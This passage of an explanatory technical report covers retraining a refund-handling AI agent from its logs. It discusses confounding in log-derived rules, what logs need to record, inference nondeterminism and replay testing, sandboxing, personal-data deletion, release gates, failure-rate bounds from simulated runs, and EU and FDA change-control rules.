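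A program that derives rules from these logs finds 600 immediate refunds and a 2% rate of false claims. It finds no reason for the handovers, so it derives the rule that the agent should refund every lost parcel immediately. It links this rule to all 600 conversations, and an auditor who opens them finds that each one is genuine and supports the rule.

The simulator predicts that the agent will pay 20 false claims per 1,000 claims. After release, the agent pays 92, of which 12 are from customers in good standing and 80 are from the others.

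*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the missing assumption sequential exchangeability. Roughly, the recorded history must include everything that influenced both the agent's action and the outcome. Account standing influenced both but was not recorded, so no provenance link can point to it.

### What a usable log contains

| What to record | Why the refund shop needs it |
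|---|---|
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools, business rules and surrounding software | A refusal that was correct in March may break June's rules |
| Everything the agent received, including fields the customer can't see | Account standing may explain a decision |
| The inputs, results, errors and retries of every tool call | A refund that failed is different from one the agent never attempted |
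| The probability of each action | Engineers need it to estimate how a new policy would do from old outcomes |
| Timestamps | The agent can't have used a courier update that arrived later |
| Outcomes, including late ones | The parcel may turn up weeks after the refund |
| Human interventions and automatic defaults | Training shouldn't credit the agent with someone else's decision |

Keeta stores the rules, tools and prompt that applied to each failure. It also left conversations out of its first training set if the log lacked the evidence needed to judge them.

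The probability of an action is easy to record when a streaming policy chooses among six bitrates. But a language model can offer the same partial refund in thousands of wordings, so the probability of one exact message is not the probability of the offer. An operator can avoid this problem by using a separate random draw to choose between a few permitted actions, as in randomised logging, and recording the probability of each.

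Even detailed logs can be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases. The logs for one provider recorded a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent that setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it entered a default, which the logs don't distinguish from a real decision. It also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision varied and left the tools' results empty. An operator that trained an agent on such logs could teach it decisions that no model had made.

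### Why running an agent again gives a different result

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. At temperature zero, it picks the most likely token every time, but its answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the result of each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference may decide between two almost equally likely tokens, and the choice affects the rest of the answer.

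In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems, or 2.5%. If each of ten model calls in a refund conversation independently had the same 2.5% chance of changing, about 22% of conversations would contain at least one change.

Their system keeps the order of the additions fixed and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the servers' own deterministic modes. The guarantee requires the same hardware, software and settings. Keeta could use such a method because it runs CARE-31B itself, but a company that rents a hosted model doesn't control the server, and the provider may change the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats repeating a prompt a month later as a new experiment. *Causal Agent Replay*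 (2026) reports how often a hosted model repeats its recorded action and doesn't guarantee an exact match.

Live tools add further differences. When engineers rerun a refund case, the parcel may have arrived, or the payment system may reject a refund that it has already made. Keeta's simulated business system avoids this because its records change in a fixed way. Repeated runs of a case therefore differ only because of the two language models playing the agent and the customer.

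How reproducible an agent looks also depends on whether engineers compare its decisions or its tool calls. In Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of data-repair cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a faulty record, but only one run called the tool that alerts a human.

### Replaying a run from its record

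An operator can reproduce a past run exactly by storing every model and tool response and replaying them. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each stored model response by a fingerprint of the full request, including the messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), the recorder must capture every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run. The code and settings must also stay the same, the rest of the software must be deterministic, and the replay must check each request before it returns a stored result.

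An execution log lets an investigator see how a wrong refund happened, but it can't show what a retrained agent would have done. If the retrained agent asks a question that the original agent didn't, the log doesn't contain the answer.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) test repairs by replaying some recorded steps and running others live. In one of their six example incidents, an agent refunds an amount equal to the order number. The test replays the model's faulty request but runs the repaired refund tool live, to check that the tool's new limit blocks the payment.

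They then made 192 small changes to the six repaired tools. The tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of the 192 changes did not affect the decision on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. A replay test can show that a repair stops one recorded mistake, but a similar request with a different amount may still get through.

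### Keeping training away from real systems

To support the third claim, an operator has to keep live passwords and payment credentials out of the training environment, block its network access to live systems, and replace every tool that can change something. Trace2Env's simulator never contacts the original system. Keeta also tests its agent against simulated orders and refunds.

Some of the other environments are less isolated. Terminal-Universe's containers have internet access, and Nubank's simulator can leave read-only tools connected to the real system. Although those tools can't issue refunds, they can bring real customers' details into a training run.

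Replay can also cause real actions by accident. Chronicle plays back only the calls that developers have marked for recording, and an unmarked call runs live. If a developer forgot to mark the payment call, replaying an old refund could pay it again. Chawla and Koul advise running any live call to a destructive tool in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no damage.

Isolation protects customers only while the agent is training. A policy that learns in a sealed simulator to refund every claim will lose real money after release. The whole loop isn't isolated either, because each round of Keeta's retraining uses mistakes the previous version made with real customers.

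### Personal data and deletion requests

Refund logs contain names, addresses, order histories and anything else customers mention, such as an illness or money trouble. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it stores a record. Jiang and colleagues require de-identification, restricted access and a log of who used the data. They also keep customer identifiers out of prompts. These precautions matter more because Keeta has an outside company's model inspect its conversations.

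Removing personal data from a log can hide the cause of a failure. If the agent confused two similar addresses, a log with both blacked out won't show the mistake. Replacing them with consistent labels, such as "address A" and "address B", still shows that they differ. But a shop that keeps the key to the labels still holds personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The GDPR also lets people ask a company to erase their data in many circumstances. Deleting the original log may leave copies behind. Trace2Env's worldbook keeps recorded responses word for word, and training examples or the profiles of simulated customers may contain other copies. Provenance links can lead the operator to those copies. If a deleted conversation supported a rule in the simulator, the operator also has to check whether the remaining logs still justify the rule.

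Deleting a training example doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The exact remedy is to go back to a version that wasn't trained on the example and retrain from there without it. Keeta built each version from the previous one, so fully removing a conversation from V0's training data would mean rebuilding all six versions. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights instead, but it is hard to verify that the information is gone.

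The law doesn't always require a shop to do more than erase the logs and their copies. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case by how likely someone is to extract the data. The shop would therefore need evidence from attempts to extract customers' details from the model before it could say that erasing the logs and copies was enough.

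### Comparing the checks before and after release

The fourth claim depends on the promotion gate, the set of conditions a new version must meet before it replaces the old one. Operators can combine several checks, and each can miss different problems.

| Check | What it adds | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | Whole conversations with no customer at risk | Anything the simulator lacks |
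| Shadow running | The new version's response to real requests, which no customer sees | Effects of that response on the customer |
| Staged release | Real effects on a small share of customers | Rare or slow harms |
| Live A/B test | A fair comparison of average results | Harms that the chosen measures don't cover |
| Human approval | Judgement about risks that the scores omit | Problems absent from the evidence the approver sees |
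| Rollback | A quick return to the old version | Damage that has already happened |

Shadow running is most informative for the first reply. If the old agent paid immediately but the new one would have asked for evidence, the customer's next message responds to the payment. From that point on, shadow running has the same flaw as a replay simulator.

A staged release limits the damage from a mistake, but the operator may still not notice it. Suppose the new version makes one wrongful payment per 1,000 conversations, and the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month. Releasing it to 1% of customers for a month gives a 63% chance of at least one wrongful payment, while a full release would lead to about 100. comma.ai similarly releases its nightly version to volunteers.

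Even with a gate like Keeta's, a live comparison that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the new version is at least as good. V5's results are compatible with customer satisfaction about 3 points below GPT-5.4's. To support that claim, an operator would have to decide in advance how large a loss it could accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. With a limit of 2 points, V5's published results would not be enough.

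To be able to roll back a release, the operator must keep the old prompt and tool definitions as well as the old weights, and check that the old version can follow rules introduced since its release. The operator should also label the logs from the failed release, so that the next round of training doesn't use them as good examples.

### What 3,000 clean simulated runs prove

Suppose the refund agent completes 3,000 simulated conversations without a wrongful payment. If its true failure rate in the simulator is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

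(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 runs it is about 0.1%. At 100,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 wrongful payments.

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the simulator. Suppose 2% of real claims should trigger a fraud check that the simulator lacks, and the agent wrongly pays half of them. The live failure rate would then be at least 1%, ten times the bound. Another million simulated runs would lower the bound without revealing these failures.

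The bound can be misleading even within the simulator:

- If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 situations repeated 30 times each, the runs aren't independent. Counting only the situations, the agent could fail in up to about 3% of them.
- If the program that checks for wrongful payments finds only a third of them, the bound rises to 0.3%.
- If the shop tests 20 versions that each fail in 0.1% of conversations, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean record. A version chosen for its clean record therefore needs a fresh test.

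Keeta's test has 559 cases, so a kind of violation that never occurred in the test could still occur in about 0.5% of similar conversations.

### Legal duties for systems that change after release

The EU's AI Act applies its main logging and change-control duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. High-risk systems must record events automatically. Their providers, and the organisations that use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, require something different. The Act doesn't specifically require logs to include the probability of each action, so a log that complies may still be inadequate for retraining.

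A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs, a danger when each release produces the next set of logs.

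These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

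If a refund agent needed such a plan, the plan might let the shop retrain the agent on new failures and release it once it passed a specified test. Letting the agent approve much larger refunds would probably fall outside the plan and need a new review. The regulator would approve the test in advance but would not examine every version that passed it, so if the test ran in a simulator, the plan would also depend on the simulator's accuracy.
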